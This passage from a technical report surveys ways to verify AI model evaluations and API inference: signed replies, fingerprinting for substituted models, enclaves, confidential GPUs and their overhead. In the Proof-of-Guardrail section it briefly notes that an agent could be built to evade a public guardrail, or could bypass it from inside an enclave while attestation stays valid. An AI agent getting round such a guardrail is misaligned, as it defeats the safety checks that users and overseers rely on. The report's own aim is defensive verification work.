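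The simplest solution would be for vendors to sign their replies. Guan proposes a format for this called AEX. The vendor's server hashes the request and the response, signs the two hashes together, and returns the signature in one extra field of the normal reply. The customer can include a nonce, and can require a signature so that the server must return an error instead of an unsigned reply. For streamed replies, each piece extends a chain of hashes, which exposes missing or reordered pieces.

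The customer can also have the signature cover only certain fields of the request, because gateways sometimes add harmless ones on the way. An evaluation should have the signature cover the whole request, because otherwise the operator could exclude the field that contains the prompt from the signature.

| | Enclave | TLS notary | Vendor's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the reader trusts about the exchange | Chip maker, cloud (on some platforms) and certificate authorities | Notary and certificate authorities | Vendor |
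| Needs the vendor's help | No | No | Yes |
| Covers sampling and scoring | Yes | No | No |
| Identifies the weights | No | No | No |

Guan states that a signature doesn't prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt. A signature would still be useful, because a vendor that served a different model from the one named in its signed reply would have signed a false statement. So far, AEX has been tried only in a prototype with simulated services.

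Vendors could also make their bills verifiable, which would help an auditor who compares bills with published runs. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a protocol for services in which an agent calls models through a broker. The user signs a spending policy, and at each handover both parties sign a record of the call. An auditor then matches every call the provider accepted to exactly one receipt. A broker that bills one call twice and omits another fails the check, even if the total looks right.

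With receipts that the provider only signs, TokenProv kept between 94% and 107% of normal throughput and took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request. To prove that the charge matches what a registered model did, the provider needs either an enclave or a cryptographic proof. It can postpone computing the proof until an audit, which in one test cut the delay for eight calls from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. All of this needs the provider's cooperation. For an evaluation, the handover records would be more useful than the charges, because the other party could reveal calls that the operator left out.

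### Testing from outside for a substituted model

Without the vendor's help, outsiders can only use the API's replies to infer which model is running. Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that models usually named their family correctly but gave the right size or precision less than 5% of the time, and that a hidden instruction could often make them identify as a different model.

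The best results for closed models come from *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which uses facts that a model can only just recall. The auditor asks the official API for obscure numbers, keeps the questions that the model answers the same way every time, and stores the answers. Wrong answers are useful too, because another model is unlikely to make the same mistake. The auditor then asks the suspect service the same questions and counts how often its answers differ from the stored ones.

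Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, disagreed with its own stored answers on 1.3% of 224 questions. To allow for chance, the test assumes a true rate of up to about 4.4% and flags a service if its number of disagreements would be improbable at that rate. One reseller's version of Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on 43.8%.

Across 16 models, the method detected all 155 cases where a model was replaced by one that was cheaper or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine models or in another 28 tests with newer models in September 2026. With only 44 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs 67 cents once the questions exist.

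Fang and colleagues also compared their method with four others on five models. They varied the system prompt, the randomness setting and the retrieved text, all of which an honest service might change.

| Method | What it compares | False alarms | Substitutions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | Answers to barely known facts | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | Biases in supposedly random output | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
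| LLMmap | Replies to a fixed set of prompts | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | How replies change when the prompt changes slightly | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| MET | The overall distribution of replies | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

KBF's developers ran this comparison, so the conditions may favor their method. But a method that wrongly flags an honest service in 29 of 30 tests is unusable under those conditions.

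Services that substitute another model only some of the time are harder to catch. In simulations with two rounds of questions, a budget model had to answer 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before KBF had a 95% chance of detecting it. For substitutes of the same class, the range was 22% to 55%. A service that recognises the questions can avoid detection by sending them to the genuine model, though the auditor can keep generating new ones that look like normal requests.

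The more serious limit for an evaluation is that KBF needs a trusted reference, which for a closed model is the vendor's own API. The method can show that a reseller's endpoint differs from the vendor's (it flagged 7 of 28), but it can't show that the vendor is serving the model it advertises.

Fingerprinting could still help detect one way the vendor could cheat, which is giving the evaluator a better model than customers get. The operator could collect a fingerprint during the evaluation by sending a set of questions from the same account, and customers could later repeat those questions from their own accounts. If the vendor had given the evaluator a better model, the answers should differ. Nobody seems to have tried this, and an ordinary model update between the two dates could cause the same difference.

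An auditor who has the weights can run more sensitive tests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the API once and to a local copy of the model 100 times. They score each reply by how likely its words are under the local copy, then see where the API's reply ranks among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. Because the API gets only one normal-looking request per prompt, the provider is unlikely to notice the test.

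Zhu and colleagues report the chance of detection, averaged over shares of substituted replies from none to all. With 100 prompts, the average was between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden instructions that remove a model's safety behaviour. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for copies with weights rounded to 4 bits. For 8-bit copies of two of the three models, it was 0.05, about what the false alarm rate alone would give.

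Other methods also fail on 8-bit copies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained classifiers to distinguish the original models' text from that of their 8-bit versions, but they did no better than guessing, at about 50% accuracy. Outside tests can therefore catch a vendor that swaps in a clearly different model, but they can easily miss one that saves money by rounding the weights.

### Why asking again gives different replies

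Even an auditor with the weights may not be able to confirm which model an API is running by asking the same questions again and comparing the replies word for word. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested this method on two small open-weight models with 100 prompts and the randomness turned off, and the replies from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from the local copies.

Much of the variation comes from batching. A server processes requests from many customers together, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. As with the scoring programs, a different order gives slightly different totals. This is usually harmless, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the reply. Different chips and serving programs cause the same problem.

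Small formatting differences can also distort a comparison. Zhu and colleagues found that MET flagged one Mistral service in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. After they restored the space, MET flagged the service in 21% of trials.

Some serving programs for open-weight models now offer somewhat slower deterministic modes, which do the arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size. In these modes, a model should give exactly the same reply each time if the weights, chip, software and settings are the same, so a rerun becomes strong evidence.

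Tolerance-based checks allow for variation in replies. The auditor runs the recorded reply through its own copy of the model and checks the probability the copy assigns to each word. If the reply is genuine, nearly every word should be reasonably likely, whereas a different model will eventually use words that the copy rates as very unlikely. This is more efficient than generating the reply again, because the copy can process all the words at once. The auditor has to set the tolerance wide enough for honest differences between machines, which leaves room for a lightly rounded version of the model to pass.

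An outsider can't use either approach on a closed model, because both require the weights. A vendor could make its API deterministic without releasing the weights. Two customers could then ask the same question and compare replies. A mismatch would suggest that the vendor had served them different models. Matching replies would show that they got the same model, but not which one.

### How many questions it takes to notice a worse model

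Benchmark scores themselves are a poor way to detect a substitution. Suppose the model is known to answer 70% of the corpus correctly, and the vendor replaces it with one that answers 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35))² / 0.05² ≈ 680 questions

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm level of a two-sided test, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.05 is the size of the drop.

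With the 200 questions in the invented example, the operator has only about a 34% chance of detecting the drop. If the 70% is an estimate from another random sample, each sample needs about 1,380 questions.

Smaller changes are impractical to detect this way. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, rounding Llama-3-70B's weights to 8 bits lowered its MMLU score from 78.17% to 77.84%. Detecting that difference would take about 120,000 questions, and MMLU has only about 14,000. KBF can work with a few hundred because it selects questions on which models disagree, whereas both models give the same answer to most benchmark questions.

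### Proof-of-Guardrail

The same design can cover an AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its replies. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who claims that an agent's replies pass through a guardrail, a program that checks for unsafe or false content. Users can't see whether the guardrail runs, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

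The proposed solution is to put a public wrapper program, which includes the guardrail, in a Nitro enclave. The enclave's measurement covers the wrapper. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and all its inputs and outputs go through the wrapper. When a user requests proof, the enclave produces an attestation report containing a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply. In tests, users could detect every change to the guardrail's code, the report or the reply.

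Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 through its API. The enclave made the measured steps between 25% and 38% slower. The paper gives the average as 34%, although its four published figures average 30%. The vendor's speed may account for part of the slowdown, since individual response times varied widely. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Evaluators can reduce this added time by requesting one report at the end instead of one for each of the 200 replies. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for a basic machine that could run the agent without an enclave.

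Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof that an agent is safe. Guardrails make mistakes, and the content filter Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe examples. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also study it and design an agent to evade it.

The private agent is also a risk because the measurement doesn't cover it. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail while the attestation report stays valid. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text prompts, not code. The same risk arises when the model under test writes code during an evaluation, so the operator should run that code in a separate enclave from the one that holds the signing key.

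The content filter in these tests was also a model, Llama Guard 3, which the wrapper called through OpenRouter. The attestation report can't show which model gave the verdict, as with a judge model behind an API. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such outside services.

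## Running an open-weight model under attestation

If the hypothetical operator tests an open-weight model, it can download the weights and run the model in its own enclave. The record can then identify the weights, their precision and everything the software added to the prompt. The operator can also keep its test questions secret, because no vendor sees them.

Large models need GPUs, though, and an ordinary GPU is outside the enclave, so the cloud provider's software can read its memory or tamper with its computations. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues avoided this problem by running a small model on the CPU alone, which was very slow. Confidential GPUs, which can be included in an enclave, have since become much easier to rent.

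### How a GPU joins the enclave

NVIDIA makes the confidential GPUs on the market, including the H100 and H200 from its Hopper generation and the newer Blackwell models. According to NVIDIA, each Blackwell chip holds a private signing key, fused in at the factory, that no software can read. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Hopper GPU uses such a key to join a confidential VM.

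1. Boot. The GPU starts in confidential mode, measures its own hardware state and firmware, and creates an attestation key, which it signs with its built-in key.
2. Connect. The GPU and the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM agree on session keys.
3. Encrypt. Data passes between the VM and the GPU through a buffer in ordinary memory. Both sides encrypt what they put there, so the host sees only ciphertext.
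4. Report. Software in the VM sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns the nonce and its measurements, signed with the attestation key. A verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the security company CENSUS, found that the GPU's report covers the GPU's startup firmware, its permanent hardware settings, and the firmware that the driver loads into it. It doesn't cover the driver itself. A tampered driver could sabotage the key exchange in step 2, so the processor's report has to cover the driver as part of the measured disk image.

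### Tying two reports to one machine

The reader now has two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU, and both can be genuine even if they come from different machines. A dishonest operator could run the approved software on a machine with an ordinary GPU that it controls, and attach a report from a confidential GPU elsewhere.

CENSUS used early-access Google Cloud machines that combined Intel TDX with an H100. Intel's service for checking the TDX and H100 attestation reports together didn't work there, so CENSUS linked them by hand.

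1. The client sends a nonce. The VM generates a key pair and a certificate, then gets a TDX report that contains the nonce and the certificate's hash.
2. The client checks Intel's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
3. The client opens a TLS connection to the VM and checks that it presents the same certificate. Only the measured VM has the matching private key.
4. The VM confirms that its GPU is in confidential mode and not in development mode, obtains the GPU's report, and has NVIDIA's attestation service check it.
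5. The VM returns NVIDIA's signed token over the same connection. The client checks the token and only then uploads its workload.

In this procedure, the VM picks the nonce for the GPU's report, and the client never communicates with the GPU. The client therefore relies on the measured software to have requested the report from the VM's own GPU and not one elsewhere. This is reasonable if the reader can inspect the source code and rebuild the image, but without that check, two valid signatures provide little assurance.

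A combined token is easier to check. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for serving models confidentially, uses an Intel Trust Authority token that covers a TDX machine and its H100 under a single signature. Software inside the VM collects the attestation reports for both, so the reader still needs to know what that software is.

### Gaps that CENSUS found

CENSUS rebuilt an Ubuntu image and predicted several of the boot measurements exactly, but it could not trace every layer to source code. Google signs the firmware that starts the VM but did not publish its source. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module, which isolates the VM, and compare the result with the measurement in the report. For these layers, the reader can see only that the machine ran what Google or Intel said it should run.

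Intel can also derive the private keys that certify each processor's attestation key, so it could sign a false report that passes every check. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but it did find and report a non-malicious bug in Intel's verification service. CENSUS recommends comparing the fields in Intel's token with the original report instead of relying on the service's verdict alone.

An NVIDIA driver newer than the one in the deployment guide crashed the VM, so the operator should pin the driver version. The VM also has to switch the GPU to a "ready" state after every reboot, and the GPU's report doesn't show whether the VM has done so.

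These were preview machines. Lugani and Narjala announced in June 2026 that Confidential Space, which measures the operator's container, was generally available with H100s.

### Getting the weights into the report

Neither report identifies the model by default. The GPU's report would look the same whether the chip was running Llama or a weather simulation.

The weights can be built into the measured image, but this is clumsy for large models and wastes memory on Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues found that a Nitro enclave can need several times its image's size in memory at runtime, so they sent the weights in after launch.

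In that case, the measured program has to hash the weights as it loads them. It can put the result, *W*, in the processor's report next to the nonce *n* and the enclave's public key *pk*:

```
W      = SHA-256(weights || tokenizer || chat template || settings)
report = Sign(chip's private key; m, v, hash(n, pk, W))
```

As before, *m* and *v* are the measurements and the firmware version. The tokenizer file defines how the model splits text into tokens, and the chat template is the fixed text around each message. Changing either one can change a score even if the weights stay the same. Since the model is open-weight, a reader can download the same files and recompute *W*.

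Alternatively, the operator can write the expected *W* into the program so that it loads nothing else, and *m* alone then determines the model. This is simpler for a single test, but reporting *W* separately is more convenient for testing many models with one image.

The program must hash the same bytes that it runs. If it hashes a file on the host's disk and then reads the file again to load it, the host can swap the file in between. Hashing the copy in the enclave's memory prevents this. At the speed that Karamuk and colleagues measured for their corpus, 10 GiB in 25 seconds, hashing 400 GB takes about a quarter of an hour. A Merkle tree would let several processor cores share the work.

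### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* was the first worked design for a whole evaluation of this kind. It assumes that a model's developer and its auditor don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret. In each of the design's three protocols, an enclave first generates a key pair and publishes an attestation report that contains the public key.

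**Preparation** is optional. The developer checks the report and sends the enclave its encrypted model. The enclave makes a smaller copy by rounding the weights, hashes both versions, and returns the encrypted copy. It also publishes a report containing the two hashes, which shows that the copy was made from the original.

For the audit, the developer sends the enclave the encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off compartment, so that neither the model's code nor the auditor's can interfere with the measurements. It publishes one aggregate result with a report, then shuts down.

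**Inference** happens after the audit, when people use the model. A new enclave fetches the published audit reports, loads the model, and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. A user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the reply with an attestation report that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. The user can then check that the reply came from the model that passed the audit, which an ordinary benchmark score can't show.

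The design has two weak points. One is that the published pseudocode puts only the hashes of the model and the test into the audit report, although according to the text the report also binds the result to them. Anyone who implemented the pseudocode literally could attach a genuine report to an invented score. Adding a hash of the result to the report would fix this.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that preparation lets a developer deploy the full model while convincing others that an audit of the small copy is a valid approximation. The attestation report proves where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original, so the audit score measures only the copy.

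The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with weights rounded to 4 bits, in an AWS Nitro enclave. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered summarising news articles, general knowledge (MMLU) and responses to toxic messages. The same prompts also ran on two ordinary machines and on a GPU with 16-bit weights.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
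|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Summary similarity (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

Inference costs $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary four-core machine and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore costs about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary machine and 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary machine with the GPU.

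Isolation accounts for very little of that difference. The enclave was only 10% slower than the ordinary machine with four cores. It cost twice as much per hour because a Nitro enclave must leave some cores to its parent instance, so the customer has to rent a larger machine. The rest of the difference comes from not having a GPU.

For a small evaluation, running time matters more than cost. If the hypothetical operator's 200 replies average 500 tokens each, generating these 100,000 tokens in the enclave would cost less than $6 but take 15 hours, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU.

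The first three columns use the same 4-bit model, so the spread in accuracy from 48.6% to 52.6% is mostly due to chance. In a separate test outside the enclave, which counted only readable replies, the 4-bit version scored 56.2% and an 8-bit version scored 57.5%.

NVIDIA now supports confidential computing across up to eight linked Blackwell GPUs, with encrypted traffic between them, and the overhead is usually a few per cent. Schnabl and colleagues wrote when confidential GPUs could not yet be linked together, and expected a version using them to cut the overhead to five times at best.

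### Confidential GPUs for rent

Google and Microsoft each rent out confidential VMs with a single GPU. AWS attests much larger GPU machines, but in a different way.

| Machine | GPUs | Processor technology | Evidence about the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google A3 High | One H100, 80 GB | Intel TDX | NVIDIA's report |
| Google G4 | One RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | AMD SEV | NVIDIA's report |
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | One H100, 94 GB | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA's report |
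| AWS P6-B200 | Eight B200s, 1,440 GB in total | AWS Nitro | None from the GPU |

The A3 is the better of Google's two machines for attestation, but it is harder to get. Google Cloud lists it in three zones and doesn't allow reservations. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can rent it only as spot capacity, which Google can take back at any time, or through a queue, for at most seven days. If Google takes back a spot machine halfway through a run, the operator has a believable excuse for starting again, so logging every start is especially important.

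The G4 is available on demand and in 36 zones. Google announced it as a preview in June 2026, but Google's list of supported configurations no longer labels it a preview. The announcement names AMD SEV, not SEV-SNP, and according to the setup guide, customers should select SEV. Unlike SEV-SNP, SEV doesn't give the VM an AMD-signed report on request, and its memory protection is weaker.

NVIDIA's chip signs the G4's GPU attestation report. Google's virtual security chip most likely signs the processor's report, as it does for Confidential Space on SEV, although a customer quoted by Lugani and Narjala says that the G4 supports hardware-signed attestation of both. Relying on Google's signature would make the G4 a poor choice for testing Gemma, Google's own open-weight model.

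The GPU doesn't require this choice. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a server that pairs the same GPU with SEV-SNP and says TDX works too. Google combines TDX with Blackwell GPUs for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, but doesn't list that combination among its standard machines.

Microsoft's *nccadsh100v5 series* describes an Azure machine with 40 processor cores, 320 GiB of memory and one H100. Microsoft says its attestation service can assess the confidential VM. The operator should therefore plan to check the GPU's report through NVIDIA and link it to the VM's attestation, as CENSUS did.

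AWS's instance attestation covers machines with GPUs, as AWS said at launch. But the attestation report contains nothing from the GPU, so the reader has to trust AWS's Nitro design to keep everyone else away from the GPU. In return, the machines are far larger. The P6-B200 has eight Blackwell GPUs (AWS, 2026).

Customers who want eight GPUs in confidential mode need a specialist provider or their own server instead of these machines. Super Protocol, a company named in Google's announcement, offers software for running confidential AI on Google Cloud, other clouds and customers' own servers.

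### Why overhead figures disagree

Published measurements of what confidential mode costs range from almost nothing to more than a third of a GPU's throughput.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenPcc* | One H100 | Llama-3 8B, 16-bit | 3.8% (median) |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit | About 26% to 39% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5 397B, 8-bit | 1.0% to 7.5% |
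| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | Qwen3 8B, 16-bit | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | One B200 | Qwen2.5 72B, 4-bit | Under 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 229B, 4-bit | About 3% |

For the second row, Schambach and colleagues give the throughput overhead as 35.0% to 62.8%. This seems to measure how much faster the unprotected machine was, which would mean that throughput fell by 26% to 39%. If throughput had fallen by 62.8%, each token would have taken 2.7 times as long, but they report that the time between tokens rose by at most 73.9%.

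NVIDIA's headline is that confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal speed. Its own table runs from 92.5% to 99%.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains most of the disagreement. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but may still welcome a low overhead figure. They compared each model with and without protection on the same server, and traced the overhead to three causes.

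The first is the time encryption adds to sending the GPU instructions. To produce each token, the processor sends the GPU a series of small jobs, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. One model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 jobs per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds. An unprotected step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the protected one took about 50% longer. The added time is fixed, so it matters much less when each step takes longer, as it does if the model is larger or answers more requests at once. Software can also reduce the delay by recording the whole series and submitting it as one job, which cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

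The second cause is that the GPU sits idle while data is copied from it. Serving software normally starts on the next token while it copies the last one back from the GPU, but in confidential mode the copy blocks all other work. This accounts for the 34% to 39% loss with standard software. The patch moves the copying to a separate worker, and in one test it reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without encryption. The patch was not yet standard in the main serving programs. NVIDIA used it in its own test, while Schambach and colleagues used serving software from early 2025, which probably explains their high figures.

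*OpenPcc* reported a low overhead with a small model and older software. The model used 16-bit weights and took about 11 milliseconds per token, so a fixed delay was a small share of the total. The unprotected baseline also included the overhead of passing requests through a gateway.

The third cause arises only with several GPUs, which have to encrypt what they send each other. This reduces the bandwidth between them by 10% to 18%. The percentage loss in speed is smaller for longer replies, because most of the traffic that causes the delay occurs while the model reads the prompt. With eight GPUs and prompts of 1,024 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048. The loss is therefore close to its highest on a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers and close to its lowest on a test of long reasoning.

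For an evaluation, none of this should matter much. Even a 39% loss turns a ten-minute run into one of about 16 minutes. Attestation adds a few seconds at the start. *OpenPcc* needed 2.0 to 3.3 seconds for both reports. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds, but skipped some checks because their system was pre-production.

### OpenPcc as a serving stack

An operator doesn't have to write the serving software from scratch. *OpenPcc* comes with an open-source prototype that runs on TDX and an H100. Its three parts are a client, a gateway that forwards encrypted requests, and an inference node that runs the model with vLLM, a widely used serving program.

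The node binds its public key to a combined token from Intel, much as the invented operator's enclave binds its key to its report. The client checks the token against its policy before encrypting a prompt. The gateway can reuse a token for five minutes, so most requests don't wait for a new one. The node has no remote login, and it deletes each prompt and its working data before sending the reply.

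An evaluator would have to tighten the policy. The client accepts processors whose firmware status is "out of date", which may be tolerable for a chat service, but a sceptical reader of an evaluation could easily object to it. According to the security analysis, the client checks the measurements of the firmware, the kernel and the application, but the description of the implementation mentions only the firmware measurement. A client that checked only the firmware would accept a node with altered serving software. The token's custom field contains the node's key but not a hash of the weights, so the operator would need to add *W*.

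### Checking the work of an ordinary GPU

If no confidential GPU is available, an enclave on the main processor can check an ordinary GPU's calculations. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large matrices, and checking a product is far cheaper than computing it. To check that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the enclave picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, and checking it takes about 50 million. A wrong answer might pass one check by luck but is unlikely to pass several checks that use different random vectors.

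*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Older methods ran some of that calculation in the enclave and spent much of their time moving data between the enclave and the GPU. The paper's system, VeriAttn, leaves more of the work on the GPU and verifies it. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn produced the first token of a reply to a 6,000-token prompt 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as an enclave working alone.

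VeriAttn protects integrity but not confidentiality, because the GPU has access to the prompts and the weights. Integrity is enough for evaluating an open-weight model on a public corpus. GPUs round their results, so the checks have to tolerate small differences, and a very slight alteration might pass. A confidential GPU is the better choice where available, since it is faster and runs standard software.

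### The largest model that fits

A model needs about 1 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters at 8 bits, and half that at 4 bits. With a fifth of the memory reserved for working data, Google's A3 can hold a model of about 64 billion parameters at 8 bits or 128 billion at 4 bits, and Azure's H100 can hold about 75 billion or 150 billion.

Eight B200s in confidential mode have 183 GB of usable memory each, or 1,464 GB in total. By the same rule, they can hold about 1.2 trillion parameters at 8 bits, or 2.3 trillion at 4 bits. The largest model in these tests, Qwen3.5, was much smaller, with 397 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid ran it at 8 bits, as did NVIDIA.

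Splitting a larger model across several machines is difficult. In confidential mode, a GPU can't send data directly to the network card, so the data must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Google Cloud also doesn't support clusters of its confidential GPU machines. Rack-scale systems, which link more GPUs, are meant for models of that size.

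## Why attested inference of a closed model needs its vendor

An operator that tests an open-weight model can load the weights into its own enclave and put their hash in the report. In the invented example, the model is closed and the operator has only an API account. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of models sold as online services, concludes that customers cannot switch on a TEE in such a service or verify its attestation unless the provider gives them access.

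Cryptographic methods also need the provider's cooperation. The review covers ten cryptographic and hardware methods of protecting customers against a provider, and customers can't adopt any of them alone. For instance, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a reply while keeping the model secret, but only someone with the weights can compute the proof. The proof system that Zhou and colleagues discuss has handled models of up to 13 billion parameters, taking up to 15 minutes per proof. Even with one proof per reply, 200 replies could take two days to prove.

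### What the vendor has to do

Only the vendor holds the weights, so the operator can rent the same confidential GPUs as the vendor but can't run the model on them. The vendor could send encrypted weights to an enclave on the operator's machine, but that is still the vendor's decision.

The vendor also has to run its serving software in enclaves and publish the measurements. Besides the model, an API includes programs that add instructions to the question, choose a machine and filter the reply. If only the model runs in an enclave, a gateway outside can rewrite the question before it reaches the model. The customer's encrypted connection therefore has to end inside measured software.

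Customers must also be able to see the attestation reports. A vendor can use attestation only internally, with its key service checking each machine before releasing the weights. Outsiders can't distinguish that vendor's inference service from an unprotected one. An evaluator needs the API to accept a nonce and return a report that contains the enclave's key.

The reports must also stay meaningful as the vendor changes its models and software. Every change to the measured code produces a new measurement, and readers need to know what changed. If the vendor updates its machines in batches, the 200 questions could reach two versions in one afternoon, so the operator's program should save a report for every machine that answers. The vendor should log each new measurement before running the code, and retire old measurements. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025),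 a design paper by a security company and an AI lab, warns of "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attacks, in which an intruder starts an outdated version that has a known flaw but that the key service still accepts.

### Why a frontier service is hard to attest

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The eight-GPU servers in the previous section can hold about 1.2 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, so some models need more than one server. NVIDIA's product for such models is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack which it describes as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. According to VentureBeat, it is the first rack-scale product to protect all three.

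Cloud customers may not be able to use that protection yet. Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reported on 1 October that CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had made the rack available. In its own October announcement, CoreWeave said only that it "intends" to extend confidential computing to this generation of hardware, starting with selected dedicated servers.

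Even one rack is a small part of a service with millions of users. A request may pass through several other machines before it reaches a GPU. In one system run by Google, each machine checks the next one's credentials before passing anything on, and the user's device deals only with the first. This is practical, but an outsider has to trust the first machine's software to check all the others properly.

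Vendors also use several kinds of chip. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 compares the chips' security designs, using public documentation from late 2025.

| Chip | Security design |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Enclave support and attestation on the GPU itself |
| Google TPU | Secure boot and a root of trust on the chip, but no documented memory encryption |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation and attestation by AWS's Nitro System, but no documented memory encryption on the chip |
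| AMD Instinct | Encrypted link to a confidential VM, but no enclave on the GPU |

Memory encryption is a poor basis for comparing chips, because NVIDIA's H100, according to elsiejang1, protects its memory with access controls instead. For an evaluation, it matters more whether the chip signs a report that customers can check.

Anthropic runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and AWS's chips, so a given question might be processed on any of them. Anthropic could restrict an attested evaluation to NVIDIA machines, but the score would then strictly apply only to the copy of the model on those machines. Customers whose requests went elsewhere would have no attestation report to compare with the evaluation's.

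Proprietary code is another obstacle, because outsiders can use a measurement of secret software only to check whether the software has changed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to let others inspect an enclave's code: shared source, which the model's owner and the cloud provider can read, and open source, which users can read too. Readers of an evaluation are in the same position as users, so shared source doesn't help them unless they trust an auditor who has read the code.

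Vendors also monitor traffic for misuse, which they can't do if the only readable copy is inside an enclave. They could put the monitoring in an enclave too, as Google does with some of its safety filters. But the vendor would then have to measure and publish the filters as well, and publishing their code would help people evade them. A vendor that deletes every conversation also has nothing to examine when it learns of misuse later. It could program the enclave to export suspicious conversations, but then the customer has to trust the rule that decides which ones are suspicious.

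### Anthropic's reference design

*Confidential Inference Systems* shows how a vendor could overcome some of these obstacles. Its design involves a model owner, a user and a service provider that supplies the machines.

1. Encrypt. The model owner encrypts the weights and architecture and puts them in ordinary cloud storage.
2. Launch. Software on the provider's machine starts an enclave containing a loader, a program that can run many different models and holds no secrets.
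3. Unlock. The enclave shows its attestation report to a key service and receives the model's decryption key, just as the operator's machine received the corpus key.
4. Serve. The loader decrypts the model, runs it on users' questions and returns the answers.

The threat model assumes that an attacker controls every machine and network outside the enclave, and that the owner, the user and the provider distrust one another. The paper does not cover the links between GPUs, or anything that happens to the weights outside inference, such as careless backups.

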